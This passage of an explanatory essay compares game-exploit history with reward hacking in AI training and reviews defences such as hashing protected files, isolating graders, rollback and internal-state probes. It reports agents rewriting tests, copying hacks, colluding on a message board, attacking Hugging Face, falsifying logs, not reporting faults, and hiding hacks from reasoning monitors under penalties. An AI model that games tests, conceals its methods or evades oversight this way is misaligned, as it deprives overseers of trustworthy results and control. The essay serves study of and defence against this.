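| Model shown the code | Settings file, 3 examples | Settings file, 10 examples | Early stop, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
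| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A source model with 14 billion parameters could evidently corrupt much stronger models. Hu and colleagues think the settings file spread better than the command to stop the tests because the file looks like a normal part of a testing system, while the command has no obvious place in a solution. Most of the smaller models copied almost nothing, perhaps because they didn't understand the trick.

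Hacking was sometimes rare on the first attempt but more common when a model had to revise its code. After seeing ten examples of the settings file, GPT-5.5 used a hack in 25 percent of the revisions it made after failing the tests. That figure comes from a limited number of failures, and the rate varied considerably between runs.

The settings-file model could cause other models to hack without writing any code itself. When it served as a planner, its written plans led every coder tested to produce at least some hacks, up to 41 percent for one model. The same coders almost never hacked with an untrained planner.

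Sources that were given only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing. In this experiment, then, to pass on more than that, a source needed both information about the weakness and rewards for using it.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a hack could survive without its source. They arranged agents in a chain, where each saw only the programs of the one before it. On ordinary problems, honest solutions generally replaced the hacks. On hard problems, which a model solved honestly at most half the time, the hacks often persisted and sometimes became more common. Along the chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs also gained more comments justifying the early stop, and the justifications became more persuasive.

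The arithmetic is similar to that of an epidemic. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs contain a hack, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. If it copies the hack with probability θ, it produces hacks at a rate of about kxθ. If it solves problems honestly at a rate u, the fraction of hacks among its passing programs is roughly kxθ ÷ u. The fraction is therefore multiplied at each step by:

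R = kθ ÷ u

The hack dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if R is above 1. Suppose an agent sees five programs and copies a hack 10 percent of the time. If it solves 80 percent of the problems honestly, R is 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so a hack in 2 percent of programs falls to 1.25 percent at the next step. If it solves 30 percent honestly, R is about 1.67 and the hack rises to 3.3 percent. The formula applies only while hacks are rare, and it assumes that no agent invents one on its own.

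In all of these experiments, the researchers showed the hacked code to the other agents. Agents left to themselves might have no reason to share it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that copies of a reward-seeking AI generally have no common goal, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions.

In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, by contrast, agents communicated with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used, and this became a message board. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within about five days, roughly 1,200 agents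 had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to cheat on the test. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own tasks. METR counted about 37,000 messages that offered information or ideas and 19,000 that asked for something. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. METR saw very little bargaining and no agents that used others' work without contributing anything.

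The agents shared their methods more generously than most professional exploiters do. Manfred kept his methods quiet because competitors would have lowered his prices, but an agent doesn't lose reward when another agent passes. Training may also explain some of the generosity, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. At least one agent did consider withholding a method in case too many users led someone to fix the fault.

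The agents also spread mistakes through the board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed a grader would read their logs and reject answers obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Agents can also appear to learn from each other when they have had the same idea separately. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model. Two of them independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart, and nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, before this series of tests began, but agents could reinvent it without remembering it, and they had set up a new one by the 8th.

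### Reports, bans and rules

Operators could often learn of an exploit most easily from players' reports. Agents have so far been much less helpful. METR searched about 1,300 logs from the July incident and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. A player can open a petition, though it may go unread for five days. Agents might report more if they had an obvious way to do so, but we can't tell from this incident.

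Bans deter players who value their accounts, but an agent has no subscription or rare items to lose. In the July incident, agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs. One agreed after another agent asked whether it accepted "permadeath". The threat of ending a run would probably not have deterred them. They gave far more attention to what the grader would accept, which fits Højmark and colleagues' results.

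Players can usually read the rules, and operators were harsher on those who knew they were cheating. Many of the agents also recognised that they were acting outside their task. Occasionally this stopped them. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. More often they noted the problem and continued, sometimes because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

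An AI developer can read an agent's written reasoning to find out what it knew, which no game operator can do with a player. But the reasoning may be incomplete. In Hu and colleagues' study, nobody had trained the four models to conceal anything, yet two of them almost always left the hack out of their reasoning or described it as legitimate. The other two did so about 30 percent of the time.

### Resets, copies and logs

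Developers have some powers over agents that game operators lack over players. An operator that restores an old save erases the progress of honest players. A developer can return an agent to an earlier version and lose only the training since then, although that may have been expensive. The developer must also remove whatever led to the exploit, or further training may produce the exploit again.

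Researchers can copy a model, which allows experiments that nobody could run on players. Højmark and colleagues gave opposite beliefs to two copies of one model and compared their choices. Blizzard could not make two copies of a player who was farming Blackmaw Hold, tell only one that the loot was a mistake, and see which kept farming. But copying also spreads faults, because if a developer releases an agent that has learned a trick, every user gets a copy with the same fault.

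Developers can also log everything an agent does, but even complete logs don't help much if nobody can read them all or trust every entry. CCP had hardly any records of what players' reactors were doing, whereas METR believed it had records of a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Many of these logs were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them and used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 7 percent of the logs also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests.

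### Predictions from the game record

The table compares eight patterns in the game record with the evidence about agents. Several verdicts each rest on a single study or incident, and newer models may behave differently.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will find faults that their designers missed | Supported | They found new faults in smart contracts and old video games |
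| More attempts will keep turning up rarer faults | Contradicted for ordinary training | Agents settled on an early exploit unless researchers rewarded new ones |
| An agent that finds a profitable fault will keep using it | Supported | Training reinforced the same trick in the grid games and on programming problems |
| Some agents will take less than they could to avoid suspicion | Supported by one case | A model with the correct answers submitted an imperfect solution |
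| Exploits will spread between agents that see each other's work | Supported | Copying rates ranged from almost zero to 85 percent, depending on the model |
| Agents will keep valuable exploits secret from each other | Contradicted | About 1,200 agents used a message board, mostly to share ways of cheating |
| Some agents will report exploits to the people in charge | Contradicted in the July incident | A few considered it and none did |
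| The best-hidden exploits will last for years | Untested | Researchers can count only the exploits they notice, and few agents stay in use that long |

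## Which defences carry over to training

Game operators got their best results by fixing faulty code, and there is little evidence that their bans deterred anyone. A developer who catches an agent hacking its reward can similarly fix the environment or discourage the agent. Fixing the environment has worked better in experiments so far, although several other game defences also work when adapted.

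### Checking what should stay the same

A developer can't audit reward the way an operator audits a money supply, because the grader creates new reward for every attempt. But some parts of a training environment should not change during an attempt, such as the test files, the grader's code and the scores of earlier attempts. A developer can check these with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. Software records the hash of each protected file before an attempt, calculates it again afterwards, and rejects the attempt if the two differ. It has to keep the hashes where the agent can't write, or the agent could change a file and then replace its hash to match.

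Hashing protected files would have exposed every successful hack in one recent experiment. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small language models programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. The models learned to replace its checks with lines that simply printed a message, which earned full marks but would have changed the hash. Hashing would not reveal a program that prints stored answers or one the agent copied from elsewhere on the disk, because neither changes a protected file.

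The money balance check still works for goods inside an environment. In Minecraft, a crafting table requires four wooden planks. The agent that made crafting tables appear without using any materials earned its reward because the grader counted only tables. A grader that also counted planks would have found four more than expected for each table.

Developers can also compare what an agent says it did with what it actually did. In *Maco-RL*, a language model graded an agent on office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. In one attempt, the software rejected 90 badly formed commands over 144 turns, but the grader still awarded the full reward of 1. The researchers then changed the grading so that only successful commands counted towards completing the task, and the agent got no credit for claiming actions that had no visible effect.

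### Keeping the grader out of reach

A well-designed game server accepts a player's request to sell ten potions but looks up the price itself. The equivalent in training is to accept the agent's work but score it somewhere the agent can't reach.

In CodeWorld, one of the environments in *Maco-RL*, the agent has to add a feature to an existing program. The grader applies the agent's changes to a separate copy of the program, then runs one set of tests that should start passing once the feature exists and another that passed before and should still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

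Separate marking protected the score, but the model could still find the original code for the feature on the disk, in folders of built files, duplicate source folders, packaged archives and an installer's cache. In one early training run, the model copied this code in 12.33 percent of CodeWorld attempts. These copies made up 42.84 percent of the rewarded attempts it learned from.

Those two figures also limit how often honest work could have succeeded. Even if every copy earned a reward, only 0.1233 ÷ 0.4284, or about 29 percent, of all attempts were rewarded. Subtracting the copies leaves honest successes at no more than about 16 percent of attempts. With so few honest successes, even a fairly uncommon trick can supply a large share of what the model learns.

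The researchers removed the build files, installed copies, duplicate source folders and any project history that contained a fix. They also isolated the test files and restored clean versions before grading. Restoring the files is more reliable than checking them for changes, because an agent gains nothing from editing a test that the grader will replace, even if nobody notices the edit.

*Maco-RL* gives no rate of copying after these repairs, so the clean-up may have missed something. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified. Amazon took a similar approach in New World, and had to close the economy a second time because it had protected only the system it knew players were attacking. Starting with an empty disk and adding only the files the task needs would be safer.

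Wu and Tang provide the clearest measurement of what isolation achieves. They trained two versions of Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, one with permission to rewrite the tests and one without. They then gave both versions permission and set them new problems. The version trained with permission rewrote the tests 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the version trained without it. For Llama-3.2-3B, a slightly smaller model, the figures were 78.9 and 1.9 percent.

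Isolation therefore blocked the hack during training and also kept the models from learning to use it, which would matter if somebody later set the permissions wrongly. The isolated models also became better at programming. When neither version could touch the tests, the isolated Phi-4-mini solved 15.2 percent of the problems, while the version trained without isolation solved 1.2 percent. These are small models with one obvious hack available, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere, but nothing else Wu and Tang tried worked nearly as well.

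### Watching for abnormal gains

A sudden jump in reward can be a sign of reward hacking, just as a jump in money set off Sony's alarms in EverQuest II. But an agent may start trying to hack long before its reward rises.

In Wu and Tang's experiments, both models often tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but their own solutions failed the new tests, so they gained little. After about ten steps they mostly gave up and tried to solve the problems honestly, with limited success. At around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that could not fail, and hacking soon became their main strategy. The same pattern appeared in five repetitions with each model.

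An alarm on changes to the test function would have gone off immediately, but an alarm on the reward would not have gone off during the first 25 steps. A developer who looked only at step 20 might have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

The models returned to hacking because honest work earned them so little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, although Llama still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each training step, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the cap, the sooner each model returned to hacking. Thaman similarly found that agents cheated more on harder tasks. Developers can therefore make hacking less attractive by including enough tasks that the agent can do, just as an operator can make duplicated gold less attractive by letting players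 earn a reasonable amount through ordinary play.

Changes in the mix of tasks make a reward alarm harder to interpret. The training method in *Maco-RL* favours tasks that the model solves only occasionally and returns to easy ones less often, so the average reward may stay level while the model improves. *Maco-RL* uses separate benchmarks to track progress instead.

A second measure helps only if it doesn't have the same faults as the first. The models in *Maco-RL* also found leftover answers in two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. If nobody had noticed, leftover answers would have raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The strict test that Hu and colleagues used was more informative because it blocked the known tricks and wasn't used in training. If developers start training on such a test, they need a new one.

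Outside organisations can supply measures that a developer has not trained on. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing reward-hacking rates for leading models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The companies train their models in many different ways, so we can't tell from these rates which defence made the difference, but a low rate is achievable, at least on these scenarios.

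### Penalties that teach concealment

The most natural way to discourage cheating is to lower the agent's reward for it. This works if the grader catches every case. Otherwise, training also rewards whatever helps the agent avoid detection.

Google discovered this by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2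 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the 26 percent rise took the model from 100 hacks to 126 over the same number of attempts. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs of hacking are not the same as confirmed hacks. Still, it suggests that most of the 61 percent fall came from hacks being mentioned less often, since the number of hacks rose.

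In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the penalised run. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. In four it uses a hack and says so, in one it uses the same hack without saying so, and in five it fails without hacking. A successful hack earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of attempt is above or below the average when the developer does nothing, penalises open hacks so that they earn 0, or discards them.

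| Attempt | No action | Penalty | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hack | +0.5 | −0.1 | – |
| Silent hack | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.83 |
| Honest failure | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.17 |

The penalty discourages open hacks but gives the silent hack almost twice as much reinforcement as before. Discarding the open hacks has nearly the same effect. The agent doesn't need to plan to hide the hack, because an attempt that hacks and happens not to mention it scores better than one that does.

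EVE Online's reactor owners also hid their gains, but they had to work out for themselves how to avoid attention. A ban removes a player's account without changing what the player knows, whereas a training penalty keeps the agent running and changes the agent itself, perhaps thousands of times. A single training run can produce the discretion that Manfred took years to develop.

Reading an agent's reasoning is too useful for developers to lose. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, the older GPT-4o read the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini and detected reward hacking in programming tasks far more effectively than monitoring limited to actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents with light training, but under enough training pressure models learned to hide their intentions, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The blog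 advises training only on the final result and never on the method used to detect misbehaviour.

Some models may be able to hide their intentions without such training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

Penalties are much safer when the agent cannot hide the offence. A grader can reliably detect a changed test file or a failed command, so an agent can avoid those penalties only by leaving the file alone or writing the command correctly.

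### Permission to hack

Developers can also tell a model in training that hacking is allowed. This deals with a different problem, the risk that a model learning to cheat on tests will also learn to behave badly elsewhere.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about some ways of hacking and then trained it in programming environments that the company had used for its own models. The model learned to hack, and it also became willing to cooperate with malicious people and tried to sabotage AI safety research, although its training had rewarded neither. When the researchers changed a line of the training instructions to present hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

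The likely reason is that the model was first trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too. Rewarding the model for cheating also strengthens its tendency towards other bad behaviour. If the instructions permit the hack, using it is just following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to change the model's behaviour in general.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect with a harmless example. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always spoke Spanish, the trained model answered in English without that instruction, but still in capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not learn it as a habit.

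According to a 2026 InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The closest equivalent in games is a public test server, where players may break things freely without being considered cheats. Operators also distinguish between players by what those players believed they were allowed to do, as Blizzard did over Blackmaw Hold.

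Giving an agent permission to hack doesn't help the developer find the fault, whereas rewarding it for reporting exploits could. With permission alone, the agent keeps hacking and never learns to do the task, so somebody still has to find the fault and repair it. But if a hack earns a reward of 1 and a report earns 0.8, training will favour the hack. The developer would also have to confirm each fault before rewarding the report, since an agent could otherwise earn reward by inventing faults. Judging by OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents seem unlikely to report faults without some such encouragement.

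### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can return to one if something goes wrong. This doesn't help for long if the original fault is still there, as one training run showed unusually clearly.

Lenient grading of office tasks in *Maco-RL* gave one attempt an undeserved reward and then caused wider problems. Two steps later, every office attempt the model was learning from contained rejected commands, 94.3 percent of the turns failed, and the reward collapsed. In game-economy terms, this was a badly set faucet, a rule that gives out currency too easily, and it was unrelated to the leftover answers in CodeWorld. The researchers restarted from a checkpoint three times and tried a different repair each time.

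| Training went wrong | Restarted from | Steps lost | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | 27 | Took 0.1 off the reward for each badly formed command | Trouble again at step 146 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | 16 | Halved the length limit and cut the maximum turns from 150 to 50 | Collapse at step 187 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | 17 | Ended the attempt with no reward at the first badly formed command | Stable to step 270 |

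The researchers ran 330 steps to reach step 270, so the three restarts lost 60 steps, or 18 percent of the total. The last repair held for 100 steps, compared with 76 and 57 for the other two. That is reasonable evidence that it worked, although it comes from a single run.

The 0.1 penalty was probably too small to matter. An agent that made three mistakes and still got full marks would have kept 0.7, much better than failing. Under the final rule, an agent lost the whole reward for one mistake. Like the 0.1 penalty, a ban is weak against a player who has already sold the gold.

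Rollback also erased progress unrelated to the fault. The model was learning to repair programs and use a Linux terminal while learning office work. Each restart removed everything it had learned about all three since the checkpoint, much as a full rollback erases honest players' progress. The office skills can't be rolled back separately, because all the skills depend on the same model weights.

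Restoring a training checkpoint avoids the mismatches that appear when a game operator restores only one player's account. In *Maco-RL*, a checkpoint includes the model, the state of the training algorithm and the finished attempts not yet used for training, all saved at the same moment. A developer still has to check those attempts, because restoring any that contain hacks would give the model the same bad examples again, just as restarting a server from a save with a duplicated chest brings the chest back.

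Choosing the right checkpoint is difficult because a habit can begin before anyone sees its effects. A developer can test saved checkpoints on the faulty task to find the last one that behaves normally. This makes it easier to tell when the habit began than it was for CCP with EVE Online's reactors.

### Acting on the model's internal state

Game operators cannot observe a player's thoughts, but researchers can examine the numbers a language model calculates as it works. Wu and Tang used these numbers to estimate whether a model was taking a shortcut, then reduced its reward based on that estimate.

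They began with 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, the first sentence described closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the score counted closures. The second described fixing the problems properly. The researchers fed 60 of the pairs to the model and recorded a long list of numbers, h, from its middle and later layers for each sentence. They then averaged the differences:

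d = average of (h for the shortcut sentence − h for the honest sentence)

The resulting direction, d, in the model's internal space corresponds roughly to taking shortcuts. A new attempt's score measures how far its representation in that space points along d. The score correctly separated the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs. For programs, a randomly chosen hacked attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97 percent of the time. Similar directions for wordiness, formality and programming style did little better than chance.

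The researchers then changed the reward, r, for any attempt that scored above the average for its problem:

new reward = r × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's score exceeds the average, and σ(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases. The researchers choose α, which sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack normally earned 3.5, while a program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73:

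- With α = 1, the hack earns 3.5 × 0.27, or about 0.9, which is still better than an honest failure.
- With α = 2, it earns 3.5 × (−0.46), or about −1.6, which is much worse.

This probably explains why Phi-4-mini still hacked 84 percent of the time with α = 1 but only 24.9 percent with α = 2. Increasing α further made little difference.

The table compares this method with the others that Wu and Tang tried. It shows the percentage of problems on which each model rewrote the tests when it could, and the percentage it solved when it couldn't rewrite them.

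| During training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open to changes, no defence | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed as the model wrote | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward reduced by the shortcut score, α = 2 | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
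| Tests protected from changes | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The shortcut score did somewhat better than the judge but far worse than protecting the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler, but they left the tests open in order to study hacking. Their method would be more valuable for undiscovered faults, where there is nothing specific to protect. The method also worked on two newer models, reducing hacking by Qwen3-8B from 75.2 to 16.0 percent.

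With α = 2, the formula takes away the whole reward of any attempt that scores even slightly above average, including honest ones. This did surprisingly little harm when the tests were protected. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of the problems with the method and 15.2 percent without it.

A more serious worry is that training might teach the model to hack without producing a high shortcut score, as Google's model learned to hack without mentioning it. Wu and Tang tried to prevent this by giving no bonus for scores below the average, but the model still gains by lowering an above-average score to the average. They also found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, which had no reason to avoid a high score. Their runs lasted 200 steps, and longer training would give a model more time to find a way round the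 penalty.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Result in games | Evidence from training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance checks | Revealed counterfeit credits in Star Wars Galaxies | Reward has no total to audit, but hashes can reveal altered tests | Carries over to files and goods, but not to reward |
| Keeping the record out of reach | Servers that set their own prices can ignore false ones from players | Models that trained with protected tests rarely rewrote tests later | Carries over well and should come first |
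| Watching for abnormal gains | EverQuest II's alarms worked within about a day | Hacking attempts began about 25 steps before they paid off | Carries over if developers also use an independent measure |
| Sanctions | Little evidence that bans deterred anyone | Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent | Risky unless the agent can't hide the offence |
| Permission and reporting | Player reports helped when staff read them | Permission greatly reduced wider misconduct, but the hacking continued | Permission limits the damage and repairs nothing |
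| Rollback | Removes the extra money along with honest progress | Two restarts failed before a stricter rule held | Carries over, but only together with a repair |
| Acting on internal state | No counterpart | Hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in one small model | Promising where nobody knows what to protect |
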